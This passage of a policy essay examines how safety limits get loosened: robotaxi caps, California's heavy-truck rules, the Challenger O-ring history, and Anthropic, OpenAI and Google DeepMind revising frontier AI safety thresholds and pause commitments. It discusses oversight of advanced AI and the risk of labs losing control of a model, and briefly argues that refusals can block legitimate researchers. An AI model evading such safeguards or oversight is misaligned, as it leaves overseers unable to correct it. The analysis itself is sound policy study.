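If the city makes that judgement, gives its reasons and sometimes refuses, there is still a limit, though a less predictable one. California's requirement that vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" works this way. If the company makes the judgement, any ratio it chooses complies. One way to tell whether the wording sets a limit is to ask, before the stage begins, for an example of an unacceptable ratio. If nobody can give one, the wording does not limit anything.

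### A cap that doubles by default

A cap that starts at ten robots and doubles every quarter reaches 160 after a year, 2,560 after two years and 40,960 after three. Bishop and colleagues' method can support this doubling if the record stays clean and the system and its surroundings don't change, because each quarter involves about as much operation as all the earlier quarters combined.

The default is more worrying because the cap rises after a quarter without injuries, but also if nobody read the injury reports. If a busy department has only a 20% chance each quarter of noticing that a fleet is dangerous, it has a 41% chance of missing the problem for a whole year, while the cap grows sixteenfold.

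The schedule also doesn't effectively limit total harm. If the company fills its cap and its robots injure one person per 10,000 miles, the city's threshold for expansion, they will injure about one person in the first quarter and about 3,700 in the quarter after the twelfth doubling. Long before then, the cap will probably exceed what the company can build.

Reversing the default solves much of this. The cap would then stay where it is until the company submits its data and an official confirms that the fleet met the threshold, so each doubling would have to pass an ordinary gate.

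### Limits that nobody measures

A city could cap a company's taxi fleet at 890,000 miles a year and then stop collecting mileage reports. A conscientious company would still obey the cap, but one that drove 2 million miles would face no consequences. Without the reports, the city also could not calculate the company's injury rate.

Occasional audits can keep a limit in force, provided that the company keeps the records and the city acts on what it finds. Audits with a 10% chance of catching a violation each month have a 72% chance of catching one that lasts a year.

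### California's ban on heavy vehicles

Until April 2026, California did not approve self-driving vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more (California Code of Regulations, *Vehicles Excluded from Testing and Deployment*). The state openly removed that ban but replaced it with a permit system that still restricts the trucks. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, has hauled freight in Texas without drivers since May 2025, but its California permit requires a safety driver. Its trucks there must also avoid roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless they are taking a direct route (The Next Web, *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*).

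The new system also gives the state more data than the ban did. While the ban kept heavy trucks from driving themselves, the state had no California record to examine. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants to test without a driver to report its autonomous miles, system failures, collisions and hard-braking events. Testing permits expire after two years unless the department renews them.

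The reasons for admitting freight trucks do not automatically apply to other vehicles and loads. The order still excludes oversize loads, bulk liquids that require a tanker endorsement, household movers and most heavy passenger vehicles. It does allow small buses run by or with public bodies and universities. The California DMV said in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that it was restricting the new heavy-duty category to property "at this time".

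In terms of fleet size alone, the change looks much more like a removal. The limit used to be zero trucks, and now the rules set no maximum once a company completes both testing phases and obtains a deployment permit. The company may state its expected fleet size in its safety case, but the order does not require it to.

Whether permits serve the ban's purpose depends on what people wanted from the ban. Permits can protect other road users from unproven trucks, but they cannot guarantee that every heavy truck has a driver, which someone concerned about truckers' jobs might have valued most. In 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in autonomous trucks.

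Opponents are trying to bring the ban back. The Teamsters union asked a court on August 5 to repeal the new rules, arguing that the department had neither properly studied their economic impact nor weighed the risk to other road users. Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, promised to reverse them. Reversal would be fairly easy while Kodiak's California fleet was a handful of trucks, as The Next Web described it. It would be much harder once shippers had signed contracts and built depots around driverless freight, even though the state would have the same legal powers.

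### How NASA removed a limit in small steps

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup. NASA and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had originally expected hot gas would never touch either seal.

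The investigation by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation changed.

| Date | What engineers found | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Kept flying, and did not discuss the damage at the next flight's readiness review |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once pressure bent the joint | Reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waived the requirement for one |
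| February 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, gas had passed the primary rings in several joints | Accepted the risk |
| June 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight |

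The limit rose from no erosion to 0.090 inches, only about 5% below the damage tested in the laboratory. When a ring then eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum, managers said the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed. They attributed the failure to a leak test at too low a pressure, which had let putty in the joint hide a faulty seal, and raised the test pressure.

But that remedy, a higher test pressure, blew more holes in the putty, and the holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Damage occurred in the joints between booster segments on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after NASA raised the test pressure there in early 1984.

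The launch constraint was supposed to make managers stop and deal with the problem. NASA's rules allowed them to lift it if they had fixed the fault or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not recur on that flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the data and checking that the damage was within past experience. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and could also waive it, so it worked much like a numerical limit that had been replaced with the words "as appropriate".

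In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch, so *Challenger*'s readiness review did not list the launch constraint. Mulloy believed the constraint was still in force, but the system for enforcing it had stopped working.

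The launch also went beyond the experience managers had relied on. The joint was at about 31°F, and the previous coldest launch had been at 53°F. In a laboratory test at 50°F, a compressed ring had failed to spring back into contact with the metal within ten minutes. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no pattern. Among all earlier flights, all four at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been less than 1%.

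### The normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People repeatedly see evidence that something is wrong, find a reason to continue, and come to regard the abnormal result as normal. Vaughan said in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

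In Vaughan's account, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. According to Psych Safety's summary, Vaughan found that they broke no rules and that the launch was a mistake rooted in ordinary organizational routines. *System Effects* notes that parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so O-ring erosion did not stand out as it does in hindsight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

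The Commission was harsher, finding that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The Commission also found that the booster managers had not reported the launch constraint to the next level of management, although NASA's procedures required them to. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody broke a rule, but it doesn't show that anyone understood the danger and ignored it.

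If the managers were reckless, NASA needed better managers, but if Vaughan is right, careful people following normal procedures could make the same mistake again, so the procedures must require a comparison with the original limit. Warnings from Thiokol's engineers partly support both views. Roger Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that the company risked "losing a flight" unless it set up a team to solve the problem. Thiokol set one up, but its members complained that they could not get the help they needed.

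The record of safe flights was always weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without an accident, which by the rule of three is consistent with a chance of loss as high as one in eight on each flight. Even if the flights had been identical, they could not have justified the confidence managers placed in them.

### Practical drift

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai use the term practical drift for a gradual rise in risk above the approved level while a system still appears safe. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, they calculate how it could happen to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. One safeguard disengages the camera system when the aircraft's position is wrong, and another applies emergency braking if it strays too far from the centerline.

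To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operator first lets the camera system stay engaged for longer. In ten taxi runs, the safeguard fails four times by its original standard. Combining these results with earlier tests lowers the safeguard's estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. The estimated risk of leaving the runway rises by 49%, but the aircraft stays in the same "low" risk category, so the change seems acceptable. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before it brakes, and the risk rises about tenfold.

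The last column below is a simple calculation that treats the paper's figures as risks per taxi run.

| Safeguards | Chance of leaving the runway | Compared with the approved risk | Chance of 1,000 runs without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 | 98% |
| Camera system disengages later | 2.4 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 98% |
| Braking also starts later | 24 in 100,000 | 15 | 79% |

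After both changes, the aircraft misses its safety target, but the operator would probably see no accident in 1,000 runs. An operator that judged the changes by accidents alone would conclude that both were harmless.

Denney and Pai recommend dividing the current risk by the approved risk and tracking that ratio over time. Comparing each risk level only with the previous one hides the total increase. Six successive increases of 49% would multiply the risk by about 11, although no single increase would look dramatic.

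They also insist that the operator keep counting failures by the original standard after relaxing a safeguard. If a late disengagement no longer counts as a failure, the failure rate can fall while the aircraft becomes more dangerous.

The numbers are illustrative, and ten runs is a very small sample. The drop in estimated reliability from 75% to 71% is only about half a standard deviation, so the first increase in risk could be due to chance. The calculation is more useful for showing how drift can go unnoticed than for showing how often it happens.

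The same problem can arise with rules that exempt small changes from review. California lets a company with a deployment permit raise its cars' top speed by up to 15 miles per hour without approval. If the company could measure each increase from its latest speed, three changes would take its cars from 25 to 70 miles per hour. If it must measure from the last speed the department approved, it needs approval to go above 40.

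### Should a pointless limit stay?

San Francisco requires a human operator within 30 feet of each delivery robot. Suppose that after several years, remote staff can stop any robot within a second, and the operators walking beside the robots have not needed to intervene in 100,000 miles. Paying someone to follow every robot would then make the service much more expensive for little benefit, and the city should probably drop the rule.

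Keeping a rule that isn't enforced could also weaken the other rules. If operators routinely stay a block away and inspectors ignore it, the company may start to treat the three-mile-per-hour speed limit as optional too. Denney and Pai compare practical drift to traffic that moves faster than the posted speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but generally raises the risk. NASA's constraint shows a related danger. When managers waive a limit before every flight, people soon stop treating it as a warning.

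But the people beside the robots may do useful things that nobody wrote down, such as moving a robot off a wheelchair ramp or noticing that pedestrians have started to avoid the street. Once those people are gone, the city loses their reports. If injuries later rise, the company may have no trained staff to send back out.

The city can often remove the restriction and keep the measurement. It could let the robots travel alone but still require reports of every remote stop and blocked ramp for two years, and bring operators back if either rate passes a set threshold. The company would have to pay for the reporting, so the city should also decide when that requirement ends, or it may become as pointless as the restriction it replaced.

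### What a removal should have to show

A decision-maker needs evidence that the next step is acceptable before adjusting a limit. Removing the limit requires evidence about every level the operator could reach, because no later checkpoint will stop the expansion.

If the city in the earlier example doubles its cap from 17 taxis to 34 and still accepts only two expected injuries a year, the injury rate must be no higher than 118 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 2.5 million miles without an injury. If the city instead removes the cap and the company could run 1,000 taxis, keeping to two expected injuries a year requires a rate no higher than 4 per 100 million miles, which would take 75 million miles without an injury to show.

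The city could reply that the taxis replace human drivers, so they only need to be as safe as those drivers. Showing that would take 4 million miles without an injury. This argument is reasonable, but it replaces the limit on total harm with a comparison to human drivers, and the city should defend that change openly. The city would also need separate evidence about faults that could stop 1,000 taxis at once, because a small fleet's injury rate doesn't measure that risk.

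A proposal to remove a limit should also identify the danger the limit was meant to control and explain what controls it now. NASA would have struggled to do this when it waived the requirement for a backup seal. Nearly two years later, a top-level review still cited "redundancy" as a reason to fly, although NASA had officially classified the joint as having no reliable backup.

The proposal should then say what data someone will keep collecting, what result would bring the limit back, and who could restore it. That person needs the practical means as well as the legal power. For example, a city that may want to put safety drivers back into 1,000 taxis has to know where the drivers would come from. If nobody can restore the limit, as when a developer releases a model's weights, the evidence has to be strong enough before anyone removes it.

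A limit should end only when someone explicitly says it is ending, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, so that critics know what they are objecting to. To catch removal in small steps, a city could add up all the increases since its last full review. If the latest request would bring the cap to more than, say, ten times the level approved in that review, the company would have to meet the standard for a removal, even if it were asking for only one more robot.

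## How have AI developers changed their own safety thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework. Each company chose its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can rewrite them. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026.

### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a clear example of the original design, which had three parts.

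1. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability. One was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon.
2. Each threshold calls for a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. A model past the weapons threshold needed ASL-3, which meant protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against thieves who do not work for a state.
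3. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could not simply go ahead. It had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were.

The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

A robotaxi company with good results earns a looser limit, but an AI developer whose model reaches the threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities has to add safeguards, which take time and money. The developer therefore has an incentive to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

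### Changes from 2023 to 2025

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the main revisions. The last column shows whether each revision adjusted or removed a limit.

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Adjustment |
| 2.0 | The ability to replicate autonomously prompts more tests, where it used to trigger stricter safeguards automatically | Removal of the trigger, but the measurement stays |
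| 2.0 | No fixed safety margin between current models and a threshold (previously a sixfold increase in effective computing power) | Removal of the number |
| 2.0 | New threshold for models that significantly advance AI research | Addition |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Removal, replaced by a promise to reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade |
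| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Adjustment |

Two of the 2024 changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk. Its reasons for the changes were plausible, since a short deadline encourages rushed tests and nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. However, a company can always appear to comply if it relaxes each rule it misses.

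In 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard's requirements on insider theft eight days before it first activated the standard, for Claude Opus 4. It argued that a weapons-maker was more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal the model through an employee. The standard still required protection against outside thieves.

### What version 3 dropped

Before February 24, 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, this meant in practice that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time.

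The commitment already had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. Under a footnote added in 2024, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

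Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made competition central to the policy. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the steps it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research needed at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by state-level attackers. Version 3 recommends that the industry adopt a similar standard, but Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical AI development work, and test its models' alignment. Anthropic could carry out that plan and still have security that a foreign intelligence service could defeat.

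| Before version 3 | After version 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay in two competitive situations | Removal, with a much narrower limit in its place |
| ASL-3 protection against help with biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic will maintain or improve it | Limit kept |
| At least ASL-4 security for models that dramatically accelerate AI research | A recommendation to the industry | Removal as a requirement on Anthropic |
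| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher needs ASL-3 security and a written argument about misalignment | No such threshold; regular reports cover misalignment | Replacement of a trigger with reporting |

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite removed the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective.

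### What version 3 added

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Earlier reports focused on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. In a risk report, Anthropic must estimate the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and compare its own safeguards with its recommendations to the industry.

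The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic must report whether it meets them, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to reach it. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Because Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, finishing early is stronger evidence that it made an effort than that its systems are safe.

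The third addition is external review, which is required when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. An outside organization must then receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish its assessment. Anthropic can request reviews in other cases, and METR had already carried out several.

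These additions give outsiders more information, but none of them stops Anthropic from releasing a model. Anthropic kept and improved its measurements but removed many of its restrictions.

### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3 requires a delay in two situations, both of which involve a model past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
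| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor lacks strong safeguards | No |
| Too little evidence about competitors | No fixed rule; Anthropic uses its judgement |

The first duty ends when the developer loses its lead, even if its model is no safer. The second is hard to trigger because it doesn't apply if even one rival lacks strong evidence that its models are safe. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of giving such evidence, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five would.

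In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it may also delay voluntarily and said it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances. The company could always do this, so the wording does not constrain it.

### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic (2026) credited the original policy with some successes. It had pushed the company to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic then gave three reasons for changing the policy.

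One problem was that Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had applied safeguards as a precaution, but ambiguous evidence did little to persuade governments or rivals to act.

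Anthropic's other reasons for the change were that governments had moved more slowly than it hoped and that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards at all. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. The highest is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

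These reasons rest on an argument about collective risk. If Anthropic paused and less careful developers did not, those developers would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose whether to pause.

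Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended it on the forum LessWrong the day it came out. He expected some people to be upset because the old policy had given the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to follow it whatever happened, and he accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not follow similar rules. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

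### The case against dropping the pause

A promise to pause matters only when the company would rather continue, and an AI developer's most likely reason to continue is that a competitor will. An exception for competition therefore covers most cases where the promise would have mattered. Anthropic's old promise also gave employees, customers and journalists something definite to hold the company to. They can still criticize a weak risk report, but they can no longer say that Anthropic broke its word by releasing the model.

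In November 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision to drop the pause. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing.

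The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract employees and customers, and rivals copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company leading that race also encourages rivals to build more powerful AI sooner. He believes that even Anthropic's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so spreading them would not make up for this acceleration. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company.

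GovAI was more favorable. It saw value in the roadmap, the risk reports and the company's honesty about its constraints, but worried that other developers would now weaken their own frameworks.

Version 3 removed a real protection if Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause. If Anthropic would have found a reason to continue anyway, the old policy offered only false assurance, and it was better to say so. Nobody can now test which is true, because Anthropic ended the commitment before it had to pause. It had met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, which suggests that it would have kept the promise while the cost stayed reasonable, but doesn't show what it would have done at the next level.

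### Thresholds that keep moving

Anthropic has also revised two of the thresholds that remained after February. One concerns new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help a skilled team cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise need, but the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold is looser for a model that speeds up experts without replacing them, and stricter for one that would enable a somewhat smaller catastrophe.

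The other concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives before the safeguards do. Under version 3.4, a model or the company as a whole can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

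Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined improvement is 9 times. At double the rate, the improvement in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but computing power tripled as usual, the improvement would be 9 × 3, or 27 times. That equals 18 months of normal progress in a year, which would not cross the threshold.

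Version 3.4 also addressed the case where AI makes research much faster but something else slows it down. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI tools double it again. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though the tools are extremely powerful, because overall progress is no faster than before. It reasons that the trend might then continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But progress could jump as soon as the other obstacle disappeared.

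This was an adjustment, since the threshold still applied and Anthropic still measured progress against it. Four months later, the company announced that it had crossed the threshold.

### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and added that the company had plausibly passed that point.

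METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear answers about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates below come from Brinsa, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

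| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR analyzed the benchmarks in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 |

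These figures are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would easily meet the requirement that automation be a substantial cause. But METR's comparison period may not match the policy's, which is the period of fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not settle the question because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said publishing that evidence could help other developers go faster.

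On November 9, Anthropic published an assessment saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a document for its stock market listing, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the first was about one model, while the second was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

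Acting on expectations makes sense for this threshold because a change of pace shows up in benchmarks only after several models have come out, when much of the acceleration has already happened. A city would be equally right to hold back a robotaxi fleet before a forecast snowstorm. But outsiders cannot easily check a company's expectations, while they can check an observed rate, at least in principle. The same wording would also have let Anthropic wait for better evidence if it had preferred not to cross the threshold in November.

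Supporters of version 3 could argue that the announcement counts in its favor. Crossing the threshold no longer risked a compulsory pause, so Anthropic had less reason to deny crossing it. Critics could reply that the admission was easy to make because it had few consequences.

### What followed from crossing it

The firmest consequence is that an independent organization must review Anthropic's next risk report if it covers models past the threshold and leaves out as much as the August report did. That report is due by February 2027 under the policy's schedule. Anthropic's plans for security research, record-keeping and alignment tests also apply, but securing models against state-level thieves remains only a recommendation.

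Neither duty to delay clearly applies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to claim that no competitor will soon have a similar model. There is also no strong evidence that every competitor could prove its models safe.

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down in some ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November he announced several steps, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*:

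- Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. The company calls this experimental.
- Outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

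Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models to improve safety.

If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. The six-week delay is a real disadvantage for a company with close rivals, while the 14-day waiting period is more of a first experiment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The steps are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when no rule requires it, but it can also end them without breaking a rule. When Anthropic updated its policy page two days after Amodei's essay, the page still listed version 3.4 as current.

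### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

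In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also dropped its threshold for persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. The company now handles that risk through its usage rules. By the test used for Anthropic's changes, this counts as removing a threshold, although some restrictions on political uses of the models remained. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

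| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top thresholds | Capability thresholds | Critical capability | Critical Capability Levels |
| Acceleration of AI research | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | For the Critical level, a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Substantially faster than historical rates |
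| If safeguards aren't ready | A duty to delay in two competitive situations | No release at High; no further development at Critical | No release until the company approves a safety case |

The companies disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous. A developer working at three times its old pace would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of the figure in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The Critical threshold can also apply to a model that outperforms human research scientists. OpenAI's High threshold applies earlier, to a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind gives no number, which leaves it more room for judgement.

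As written, OpenAI's rule against developing a Critical model without safeguards is now stricter than anything Anthropic requires of itself, but a clause in OpenAI's framework could loosen the rule.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

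The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard does little good if anyone can avoid it by using another product. Suppose 100 criminals want help from an AI model, and a rival of OpenAI has released an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 100 can use the rival's model, OpenAI's refusals stop none of them but still inconvenience researchers with legitimate questions. If only 60 can use it, because the others cannot afford it or do not know how to run it, removing the refusals could help the other 40. So the argument depends on how easily people can switch, which OpenAI would have to measure.

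The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each company's risk adds to the others'. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of its model, and a second company has an independent 1% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 10.9%. If the second company cites its rival and relaxes its safeguards until its own chance is 5%, the total rises to 14.5%. The rival's recklessness does not justify this extra risk. Anthropic's case for continuing does not rely only on this comparison, because the company also claims that its presence at the frontier makes other developers safer, which is much harder to measure.

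Competitor clauses could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 90% of dangerous requests. If each company may drop to just above the weakest, all three could end up near 90%, and ten times as many dangerous requests would get through at the first company. If a new company then enters at 70%, the others may loosen their safeguards again. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than its rival, which prevents it from loosening first but still allows it to loosen after a rival does.

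Companies would also have to judge each other's safeguards from outside, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do this. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to assume the worst about its rivals. If it then loosens its own safeguards, the rivals may take that as proof that they were right to distrust it and respond in turn.

Some of Anthropic's clauses instead add obligations. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily promise to delay a release in the meantime. If Anthropic justifies a release partly by pointing to riskier rivals, it must publish that comparison and say what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

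The previous section asked whether the reasons for a change would justify any further increase. "A competitor is worse" would justify almost any level of risk if the competitor were bad enough, so it fails that test. A clause would be safer if it covered only the specific misuse that the rival's model makes possible, required evidence that criminals can switch to that model, and expired after a few months unless the company publicly renewed it.

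A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the need for such clauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of progress and the speed at which AI can improve itself. US companies could then slow down together without having to trust each other. The law would not bind a developer in China, so Amodei also wants tighter export controls and talks with the Chinese government.

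## Who may change a limit or a threshold?

Amodei's proposed legislation would take some decisions about AI limits away from developers. For cars, nuclear plants and medical devices, lawmakers already divide such decisions among legislatures, regulators, local governments and operators. Many of these rules include a test that separates small changes, which the operator may make alone, from large ones, so that an operator can replace a worn part without permission but is still bound by real limits.

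### Congress and the 2,500-vehicle cap

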